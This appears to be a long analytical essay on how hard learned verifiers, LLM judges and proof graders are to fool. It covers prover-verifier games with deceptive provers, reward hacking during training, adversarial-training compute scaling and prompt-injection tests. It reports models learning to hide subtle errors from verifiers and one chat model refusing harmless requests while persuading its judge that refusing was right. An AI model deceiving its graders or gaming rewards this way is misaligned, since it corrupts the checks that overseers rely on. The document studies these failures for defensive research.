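*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes an experiment in which language models solve and check grade-school math problems. In each round, OpenAI's researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including the deceptive ones, and then trained new provers against it. To measure robustness, they trained separate deceptive provers and counted the reinforcement learning steps until an exploit emerged. Two of their three attacks counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored these as highly as the honest prover's correct ones.

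The number of training steps needed to exploit the verifier generally rose over five rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute remained exploitable by two of the attacks until round 4. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. These results measure attacker effort in training steps, and converting them to FLOPs also requires the number and length of the solutions generated at each step.

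The pattern did not hold for all verifier sizes. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. The researchers say that poor training settings could explain both results.

When they rewarded the deceptive prover more for being wrong than for being convincing, the number of steps to success fell between rounds 1 and 3. They suspect that the honest and deceptive provers had developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the errors.

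The errors that still got past the verifier became harder to see. Early deceptive solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people with limited time caught fewer of the later deceptive solutions. A verifier that takes more compute to attack can therefore have exploits that do more damage once found, because a human reviewer is less likely to notice them.

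Hardening the verifier this way also led the honest prover to solve fewer problems than a prover trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it.

### An attacker that pays nothing extra

An outside attacker weighs the cost of an exploit against what it is worth, but a model in training doesn't, because the developer pays for every attempt as part of ordinary training. Each attempt also comes with the verifier's score. Raising the cost of an exploit from $10 to $1,000 would deter someone who would gain $100 by cheating a company's grader, but it wouldn't stop a training run that was going to use that much compute anyway.

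The model also doesn't need to intend an exploit. Reddy M and Karmakar generated 32 honest attempts at each programming problem and found the one that a language-model judge overrated most. On average, the judge scored it 0.53 higher than its test results justified. A model told to deceive the judge did worse, because most of its programs were correct and the judge, which tended to score all programs too low, underrated them by 0.21. Finding the most overrated program requires the test results, so a judge choosing alone wouldn't always pick it. But training could still reinforce such programs, even though no model tried to write them.

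An optimizer without intent is also limited in the exploits it can find. Reinforcement learning can only reward exploits that the model happens to produce, and a developer usually penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version. An outside attacker can submit anything, so a verifier that survives a long training run may still take little compute to fool with an unusual input that no training run would produce.

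Unlike a defender facing outsiders, the developer can also end this attack at any time. For training, the useful comparison is between the break point and the planned amount of optimization. The break point is hard to see as it passes, because the verifier's own score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood, relative to the likelihood with the rubric, peaked within 100 steps of when the checkers' reward peaked. A different warning signal, the verifier's drift on relabeled outputs, failed in Reddy M and Karmakar's training run, where it barely correlated with how much the verifier was overrating the model.

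## Attack compute against adversarial training compute

A developer decides how much optimization a verifier faces during training, but can't control how much compute outsiders use to attack it. Both sides have access to more compute every year. Supporters of the third view therefore care less about how much compute an attack takes today than about how that amount grows as both sides use more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* studies this for conflict in general. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment first favors the attacker and later the defender. An article in War on the Rocks explains the pattern with software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker gets in by finding at least one that the defender missed. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker gets in 9% of the time.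 This rises to 94% when the chance is 50%, and falls back to 9% when it is 99%.

The defender wins in the end because the flaws run out. Nobody knows whether a learned verifier's exploits run out in the same way, so this has to be measured. According to the FAR.AI post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a practical reason to measure it is to find out which robustness problems will disappear as models grow and which need better algorithms.

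### The classifiers and the attacks

The main evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who measured attack compute and adversarial training compute on the same models. They started from two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, which makes it easy to isolate the effect of size. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable. They replaced the part of each model that picks the next word with one that classifies the input, then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The resulting Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers have 0.5 to 14 billion, although they adversarially trained Qwen2.5 only up to 7 billion.

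These classifiers are learned verifiers, so their results apply more directly to verifiers than results for chat models do. The six tasks were to recognize spam, judge whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations with a chatbot, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and compare the lengths of two words. The two conversation tasks are close to what a reward model does. They were also the hardest, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either, even without an attack. A seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would answer harmful questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

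Every attack added a short string to the end of the input without changing the rest. The simplest tried random strings of ten tokens until one worked. A gradient attack improved a string of ten tokens, testing 128 candidates at each step. The third, BEAST, built a string of 25 tokens one token at a time and needed only the model's outputs. Extra text could not change the right answer for the passwords or the word lengths, and for the other tasks the researchers checked a sample by hand to see whether it had.

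Adversarial training followed the cycle described earlier, with 200 newly attacked examples and 1,000 training examples per round. At most 800 of the training examples came from the pool of attacked examples. Once the pool held more than 800, the researchers favored recent examples and those the model got most badly wrong. They saved a copy of the model after each round for testing.

An attack of fixed strength would soon stop working on the improving model and leave it little to learn from. Howe and colleagues therefore made the attack stronger each round. In round r of R, the gradient attack ran for

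steps = 8 + 56 × r / R

A model with a billion parameters trained for 8 rounds, so the attack grew from 15 steps in the first round to 64 in the last. The tests used up to 128 attack steps, twice the maximum in its training. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to keep total compute similar across sizes.

### How success grows with attack compute

The success rate rose smoothly with attack compute, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues describe the relation as a straight line between the logarithm of the odds of success and the logarithm of compute:

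log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

Here p is the success rate, C is the attack compute, and a and b are fitted constants. Doubling the attack compute multiplies the odds of success by 2^a.

When success is rare, the odds are almost equal to the success rate, so the success rate grows as C^a. Doubling the compute then raises a 1% success rate to about 2% if a is 1, and to 1.4% if a is 0.5. When success is common, the failure rate falls as C^(−a), the same kind of power law that repeated attempts follow at high success rates.

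An attacker who wants a high success rate needs far more compute when the slope is shallow. Raising the success rate from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by 49, which takes 49 times the compute if the slope is 1 and about 2,400 times if it is 0.5. Going from 50% to 98% multiplies the compute by the same factor again.

To compare models of different sizes, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. This corrects for larger models using more compute per query. Pretraining a Pythia model takes about 6 × 300 billion FLOPs per parameter, so a given number of attack steps uses the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size.

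Even on this scale, larger models often had a smaller slope a, which is good for the defender. But larger Pythia spam classifiers had steeper slopes under BEAST, and model size made almost no difference under the gradient attack when the task was comparing word lengths.

### Larger models and trained models

Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. The chat versions of Qwen2.5 became steadily more robust with size, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' earlier safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues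 also found that larger chat models took more compute to attack, though how much more varied widely between attacks.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so the classifiers did not become robust by rejecting everything.

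A small amount of adversarial training noticeably reduced the success of attacks on the Pythia spam classifiers. A gradient attack using a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after training worth 0.001% of pretraining compute. For a model with a billion parameters, the training took 18,000 trillion FLOPs and the attack took 1,800 trillion, so the defender used only ten times as much compute as one attack on one email.

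Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so many more FLOPs that the total was higher. A defender should therefore prefer a large model if examples are scarce and a small one if compute is scarce. Large models that were more robust at the start kept their lead during training but didn't extend it.

### The offense-defense slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues took each saved copy of a model and worked out how much attack compute per input would reach a 2% success rate. They plotted this against the compute spent on adversarial training up to that point, including the search for attacks, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The slope of the resulting line is the offense-defense slope. If it is s, then

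attack compute needed ∝ (defense compute)^s

With a slope of 1, the attack success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. It rises if the slope is below 1 and falls if the slope is above 1. The slope was below 1 at every model size studied.

If the slope is 0.5, for example, doubling defense compute raises the attack compute needed by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Raising the attack compute needed tenfold takes a hundred times as much defense compute. If an attacker has just enough compute for a 2% success rate and both sides then double their compute ten times, the compute needed for 2% rises 32-fold, while the attacker's compute rises 1,024-fold. If the log-odds law holds with a = 1, the success rate is then about 40%.

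An earlier interpretation of these experiments was more favorable to the defender. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the researchers, said that doubling the compute used for adversarial training doubles the compute an attacker needs, which is a slope of 1. Gleave still called the balance "very offense dominated" because the defender was already using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. A slope of 1 keeps that ratio constant, but the slopes in the published paper are all below 1, so the ratio grows as the defender adds compute.

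However, the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so attacking a larger model takes more compute for the same amount of defense compute. Howe and colleagues argue that this shift matters more in the long run than the slope at any one size, because a defender can also switch to a larger model. If the shift continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation, since the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested. In the earlier talk, Gleave thought the balance changed little with size, because larger models are harder but also more valuable to exploit.

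### One attack against a whole defense

The gap of orders of magnitude is between the compute used to attack a single input and the compute used for a defense that covers all inputs. Most of the defender's search consists of running the same attacks. In the five rounds used for the largest models, the schedule calls for about 41,600 gradient steps, equivalent to 325 attacks of 128 steps each. If outsiders separately attack a few thousand emails at full strength, they use more compute in total than the defender's search did.

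Multiplying the attacker's compute by the number of inputs moves the line upward but doesn't change its slope, so the slope can't show which side uses more compute in total. That depends on how many inputs attackers target and whether they need a new search for each one. Howe and colleagues did not measure the slope for universal exploits.

At the 2% target, an attacker who uses the plotted amount of compute on each input fools the classifier on one input in 50, so an exploit takes up to 50 times that amount. The tests used 500 examples, so a 2% success rate is about ten successes, and chance alone could easily move that rate to 1% or 3%.

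Whether an attack is profitable also depends on the level of attack cost, which the slope doesn't give. Suppose $1,000 of adversarial training leaves a proof grader that costs $1 to fool, and a thief earns $100 per accepted proof. To stop the thief, the owner has to raise the cost of fooling the grader a hundredfold. That takes $100,000 of training if the slope is 1, and $10 million if it is 0.5. Spending $10 million is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 100,000 thefts. If the grader had cost $1,000 to fool from the start, the owner could have ignored the slope until attacks became cheaper.

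Both slopes describe a defender who keeps using the same method. Howe and colleagues note that gradient attacks on text are an inefficient way to find training examples, and that methods that search the model's internal representations take less compute. A more efficient search would move the line to the left and might also change its slope.

Their FLOP counts also had an error. The code sometimes missed part of the compute when an evaluation ran on several GPUs, which affected only the model with 11.6 billion parameters. They corrected the attack compute for spam by assuming that each step used the same fraction of pretraining compute as at other sizes. The assumption is reasonable for Pythia, but they describe the correction only for attacks on the classifiers without adversarial training. An undercount of attack compute would make the largest model look easier to attack than it is, so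 by itself it would hide a defender's advantage rather than create one. Still, the error affects the model that matters most for extrapolating to larger sizes.

### When the attack changes

Those who object that attack compute reflects only known attacks can say the same of the slope. But if a better attack needed a tenth of the compute at every level of defense, the slope would stay the same, which would be an advantage of the third view. Howe and colleagues tested how far this holds by training against one attack and testing with another.

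Training on the gradient attack gave good protection against the weaker BEAST attack at every model size, and this protection was still improving when training ended. Training on the gradient attack also protected models against a version of that attack with twice as many steps. Training on random tokens helped little against the gradient attack. The attack's success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited even less.

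The results were worse when the attacker put the text somewhere else. In training, the added tokens always came at the end. When the attacker inserted them 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their robustness, while many small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put them at the front, no model reliably kept its protection. (The researchers ran this last test only once, because it takes much more compute.)

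All of these attacks add a few tokens of mostly meaningless text, and moving that text to the front was enough to defeat the training. A company that trains its proof grader to resist text added after a proof may therefore get no protection against similar text placed before it. The company could train on both positions, but an attacker might then rewrite the proof itself.

The offense-defense slope was also lower, which is worse for the defender, when the test attack differed from the training attack. A slope measured against the training attack is therefore likely to make the defense look better than it is. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models may generalize to bigger changes in the attack. Their larger models did generalize when the attack text was moved slightly inward, but none was large enough to show this for text at the front.

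### How the training needed grows with model size

In the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used Howe and colleagues' published data to study how much defense compute a larger model needs. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rules before looking at the outcomes, which guards against choosing whichever method gives the most striking answer. The FLOP fault does not affect the analysis, because its largest model has 2.6 billion parameters.

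For each training run, Canale added up the compute used until a 128-step gradient attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The success rate also had to stay that low at the next test, and accuracy on ordinary inputs had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value. For the spam classifiers, the adversarial training compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training compute, with a range of 2.6 to 6 times. Because pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, the adversarial training compute needed fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

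These shares are 30 to 300 times the 0.001% in the earlier example. Canale's target is stricter in some ways, since the success rate has to stay low and the attack always gets 128 steps, but it's unclear whether that explains the whole difference. The 0.001% is best read as the share of compute needed for a first improvement.

The other tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Model sizes | Exponent | 95% interval |
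|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word lengths | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

After widening the intervals to allow for several analyses, Canale concluded that the exponent is below 1 for the first three tasks but reached no conclusion for word lengths. For spam, changing the target to 5% or 20%, or using a weaker test attack, gave exponents between 0.47 and 0.58. Canale could not calculate an exponent for models trained on random tokens, because none reached the target against the gradient attack.

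A 128-step attack on a model ten times as large takes ten times the compute, while, by the result above, the training needed to withstand it takes only four times as much. Moving to larger models therefore gives an offense-defense slope of about 1/0.60, or 1.7, even though training any one model for longer gives a slope below 1. This fits the upward and leftward shift that Howe and colleagues found.

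The result depends heavily on whether pretraining the larger model counts as defense compute. If the developer was going to build that model anyway, only the extra adversarial training counts, and defense compute grows more slowly than attack compute. If the developer chose the larger model only for its robustness, the tenfold increase in pretraining compute counts too. Adversarial training used at most about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining, so total defense compute rises about tenfold, as attack compute does, and the slope returns to about 1.

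The training schedule may account for part of the trend. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest in this analysis for 5, and in both cases the attack reached 64 steps in the last round. By the formula above, the smallest model's full schedule has about 10.5 times as many attack steps per input slot as the largest model's. If every model met the target at the same point in its schedule, the share of pretraining compute would fall about tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, which matches the fall Canale found. Canale also warns that the schedule probably makes the exponent too low.

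The four smallest models allow a partial check because they all trained for the same number of rounds. If the schedule were the whole explanation, their exponent would be about 1. The estimate is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which suggests that size helps. But four small models are weak evidence about models of the size companies use.

The exponent may also rise with model size, although the trend could be chance (p = 0.06). Canale proves that the exponent must rise if the total effort is a sum of several power laws. The fastest-growing term may be negligible for small models but dominate for large ones. A fit to small models would then underestimate the effort needed for large ones, and the defender's apparent advantage could shrink or disappear.

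### Earlier results on images

Researchers had already looked for scaling laws in image classifiers, with discouraging results. They kept the attack fixed and measured how accuracy under attack grew with training compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The attacker could change every pixel, but only slightly. The best accuracy at each level of compute followed

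accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

With this exponent, ten times as much compute raises accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. The training runs covered a hundredfold range of compute, so they provide little evidence that the formula holds for budgets far beyond that range.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a law that can level off:

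loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In this version of the law, B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial training images. Choosing model and data sizes more efficiently raised accuracy under attack to 74%, three points above the previous record, with more than 10^21 FLOPs of training. The law predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

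In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Anyone testing a proof grader has to watch for the same problem, because an attacker who rewrites a wrong proof may accidentally correct it.

We can probably learn little about attack compute from these laws. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step attack for most of their measurements, and it gave accuracies only about one percentage point higher than a combination of four attacks that used far more compute. When the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, extra search soon stops helping, and the classifier may be impossible to fool on some images, whatever the compute. But attacks on the text classifiers kept succeeding more often as attack compute increased. The text results are the better guide for proof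 graders, because someone attacking a proof grader can write anything.

Later work on images has studied other ways to use compute. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 image models and found that making the model ten times larger reduced the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, while using ten times more training data reduced it by 3.2%. But its tests included random noise, masks and style changes, which are mostly accidental changes rather than exploits that an attacker searched for. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at answer time can make models that take both images and text much more robust, provided their training has prepared them to use it.

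## Letting the defender compute more when it answers

A defender can also use more compute on each answer, by letting the verifier reason for longer or by asking it for several judgments. This doesn't require examples of attacks to train on, so it might help against attacks that nobody has seen yet. It is a better use of compute than adversarial training only if it increases the compute an attacker needs at a faster rate. With adversarial training, the offense-defense slope was below 1 at every model size.

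### Longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in writing before they answer. The team did no adversarial training for the tasks. They varied how much the models reasoned and how hard the attacker tried, which they measured by the length of the attack text, the number of attempts or optimization steps, or the number of hostile instructions planted on a web page.

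In the main experiments, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text controlled by the attacker. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. More attacker effort raised the attacker's success rate, but at any fixed level of effort the rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most tests with hostile web pages. A proof grader has a similar task when a submitted proof contains an instruction to accept it, because the rule is clear and the grader only has to follow it. Finding a well-hidden gap in an argument may be a quite different task.

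Longer reasoning did not help against every attack. When an automated attacker reworded harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules, since a reworded request may get a reply that the scoring model counts as harmful but the policy allows. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated scoring models with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that their accuracy on attacked outputs often fell to near chance.

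Attackers who could set the model's internal representation of the input directly, with no limit on its size, soon succeeded almost every time. Ordinary users can't do this, but they can try to make the model reason less, which worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker who can cause such loops also makes the defender use more compute.

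Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with the three middle levels between 15.6 and 16.8. Each average comes from 20 successful attacks, so its standard error is probably over 20%, which is too large to rank the middle levels. The levels are settings rather than amounts of compute, so these figures don't show how quickly the number of attempts rises with compute.

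### The same test on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off or prolonged it to fit budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the share of instructions planted in its input that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its success at keeping a secret rose from 60% to 80%. Larger budgets brought no clear gain on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

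For planted instructions, the attack success rate against QwQ-32B fell from 65% to 25%, so an attacker needs 4 attempts per success instead of about 1.5. A 160-fold increase in the reasoning budget therefore raised the number of attempts needed only 2.6-fold, a log-log slope of about 0.2. This comparison is rough because the reasoning budget doesn't include all of the defender's compute. The attacks were also simple, and an adaptive attacker might do better.

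Longer reasoning can even help the attacker if the attacker can read it. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained nothing the attacker wanted fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew. Wu and colleagues explain that every extra token is another chance to reveal something. This leakage matters when the attacker wants secrets or dangerous instructions, but someone attacking a proof grader only wants a verdict. A dishonest prover could still learn from visible reasoning which flaw to hide better. Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. In a simulation where models could call outside software, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% with more reasoning.

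The lack of progress on harmful requests may have a deeper cause than unclear rules. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models and found that they had largely settled whether to refuse before writing any visible reasoning. Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and forcing the models to reason for longer made no difference. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A proof grader that behaved this way would become stricter or more lenient with more reasoning, but no better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones.

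### How much depends on training

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* attacked images shown to three models and found that the benefit of answer-time compute also depends on training. The defender's extra compute came from a defensive instruction in the prompt, repeated up to five times. The table gives the average number of gradient steps a successful attack took.

| Adversarial training | No instruction | Repeated five times | Increase |
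|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2-fold |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 1.4-fold |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 2.5-fold |

Each average covers only 12 tests, and the averages in the last row have standard errors of about 8 steps. But the difference between the rows is large, and it suggests that a defender should use both training and answer-time compute, because training makes the answer-time compute more effective.

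Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found something similar for verifiers used as training rewards. They trained judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained chat models against these judges. The chat models badly exploited every judge that scored answers without reasoning, even with 14 billion parameters, getting top marks from the judge while their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the marks from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. Judges that reasoned for about 1,000 tokens did better on average than those that used 200 or 43. But the chat models also exploited reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning.

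The rising marks were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read one chat model's answers, they found that it refused harmless requests and persuaded the judge that refusing was right. This exploit also fooled gpt-oss-120b, even after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it. On a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the same 8-billion-parameter chat model beat a much stronger model about 90% of the time. The marks had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, so a shorter test could have missed the exploit. Reasoning made these judges harder to exploit, but the chat models still learned to fool both the judges and the model the judges had learned from.

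### Repeated judgments

The defender can run several judgments instead of one long one, and accept a proof only if every judgment accepts it. Suppose a wrong proof has a 10% chance of fooling one judgment. If three judgments are independent, the chance of fooling all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The attacker then needs 100 times as many attempts, while the defender uses three times as much compute. That corresponds to an offense-defense slope of about 4.2, far better than any measured for adversarial training.

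Extra judgments don't help, though, against an exploit that fools the verifier every time. Most graders probably have some weaknesses that always work and others that work only sometimes. Suppose one wrong proof in 20 always fools the grader, and each of the others has a 5.3% chance of fooling it per judgment. With a single judgment, the grader accepts about 10% of wrong proofs. If a proof must pass three judgments, the rate falls to 5.01%, and with a hundred it is 5%. The defender can therefore double the number of attempts the attacker needs, but can't raise it further by repeating the judgment.

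*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a proof grader that first looks for possible errors in a proof and then votes repeatedly on whether each one is real. At a setting where the grader rejected no correct proof in the test, raising the number of votes from 10 to 30 increased the share of wrong proofs it caught from 38.7% to 56.5%. A prover submitting similar wrong proofs would need an average of 2.3 attempts to get one accepted instead of 1.6, or 1.4 times as many for three times the votes. With a different underlying model, the share rose from 13.6% to 52.3%, so the prover would need 1.8 times as many attempts. Both gains are far smaller than independent judgments would give. The wrong proofs were a fixed test set, and a prover that searched for exploits might find some that work however many votes the grader takes.

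Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments can even make a verifier worse. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests models on checking the steps of mathematical solutions, majority voting lowered a 20-billion-parameter model's score on one task with altered solutions from 76% to 32%. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but if the model usually applies the wrong rule, voting also removes its occasional correct judgments. Voting did help another model after fine-tuning had taught it the task.

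### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using different models as judges should make their errors more independent, but the measured gains are modest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of these errors are disagreements about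 language rather than failures of logic.

More accurate judges can have more correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. Ten small open judges had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

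We can work out what these correlations would mean for an attacker who has to fool two judges. If each accepts a wrong proof with chance p, the chance that both accept it is p² + ρ × p × (1 − p). For p = 10%, this gives:

| Error correlation | Chance that both accept | Attempts compared with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 times |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 3.5 times |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 10% | the same |

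Adding the second judge doubles the defender's compute, but if the correlation is above about 0.44, the number of attempts the attacker needs less than doubles. The estimated correlation for the three strongest models is above 0.44, although 0.44 is just inside its 95% interval (0.42 to 0.68).

Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, about 0.07, between the strongest models and the small open ones. A defender could pair a strong model with a small one, but the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a grader that required them to accept a proof would reject many correct ones.

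These correlations come from ordinary mistakes, and judges may share exploits more or less often than they share mistakes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence from deliberate attacks on judges, which transferred from one open model to another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. If an exploit has a 10% chance of fooling the first judge and then a 50% chance of fooling each further one, three judges all accept it 2.5% of the time. The attacker then needs 4 times as many attempts as against one judge, rather than the 100 times needed if the judges failed independently. In the same paper, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against committees of three models and 19.3% against committees of seven, so using 2.3 times as many judges about doubled the number of attempts per success.

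### Who pays for the extra judgments

A defender who uses three judgments can stop at the first rejection. A wrong proof with an independent 10% chance of passing each one then takes only 1.11 judgments on average, while a correct proof needs all three to be accepted. The extra compute therefore goes mostly to honest submissions. Three judgments also wrongly reject more correct proofs, 14% if each one independently rejects 5%.

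Training can greatly reduce the compute a defender needs for each answer. After training, the grader in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* caught 58% of wrong proofs with almost four times less compute. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined more than 30 verifier calls per question, then trained a smaller model to imitate the combination. The smaller model kept most of the improvement in accuracy and used 97.3% less compute. But it was tested on choosing good answers, without an attacker. Replacing the combination with a single model could make attacks easier, since an exploit would have to fool only that model.

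Whether training saves compute overall depends on how many proofs the defender grades. For the 4-billion-parameter grader described earlier, 30 readings of a proof take 480 trillion FLOPs. If training cuts this to a quarter, it saves 360 trillion FLOPs per proof. Training that uses 24 million trillion FLOPs, as much as the earlier search for 10,000 exploits, would then save compute overall after about 67,000 proofs. A verifier that provides training rewards reaches that number much sooner, because it has to judge every attempt. Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run their reasoning judges as to train the chat models.

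Answer-time compute is easier to adjust than training. A company could have its grader read a $100 proof once and a million-dollar proof 64 times. It could also use more readings while it retrains a grader that someone has just exploited. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly adjusts how it checks factual claims. When a panel of judges accepts a claim but the judges are likely to share an error, the system checks the claim against evidence instead of asking more judges.

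## Whether a rising attack cost across hardening rounds lasts

The owner of a verifier can respond to a successful attack by patching the flaw or retraining on the exploit, and the next exploit may then take longer to find. Suppose a company's proof grader takes 100 attempts to fool in January, 1,000 in June and 10,000 in December, with a hardening round between tests. The grader may have become better at judging proofs in general, or the company may have removed only the exploits its own testers find first. In the second case, an attacker who searches differently might still need only 100 attempts. The same numbers could also appear if the grader had not changed and the company had hired worse testers each time.

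### How the cost depends on the exploits that remain

We can treat hardening as the gradual removal of a fixed stock of exploits. Each exploit has a discovery rate r, which is the chance that a single attempt finds it. If the defender makes T attempts and patches every exploit found, an exploit with rate r survives with a probability of about e^(−rT). Adding up over all the exploits that the verifier had at the start gives

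remaining rate = Σ r × e^(−rT)

attack cost = 1 / remaining rate

How the cost grows with T depends on how much the rates differ. Suppose first that the grader has 1,000 equally hard-to-find exploits, and each turns up on average once in 100,000 attempts, so an attacker finds one about every 100 attempts. After 10,000 attempts the defender has patched only about 95 of them, and the attack cost has barely changed. After a million attempts there are probably none left.

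The rates may instead be spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. For example, 23 exploits might take between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts to find, another 23 between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on. After T attempts, the defender has removed most of the exploits that take fewer than T attempts to find, and most of the rarer ones remain. The combined rate of the remaining exploits is then about 10/T, so an attacker needs about a tenth as many attempts to find one as the defender has made in total.

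The attacker may also search where the defender's testers never look. The testers have practically no chance of finding the exploits there, so their patches don't increase the compute the attacker needs.

The table gives the attack cost, in attempts, for all three cases.

| Defender's search so far | Equal rates | Evenly spread rates | Attacker searches elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
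| 10,000 attempts | 111 | 1,000 | 100 |
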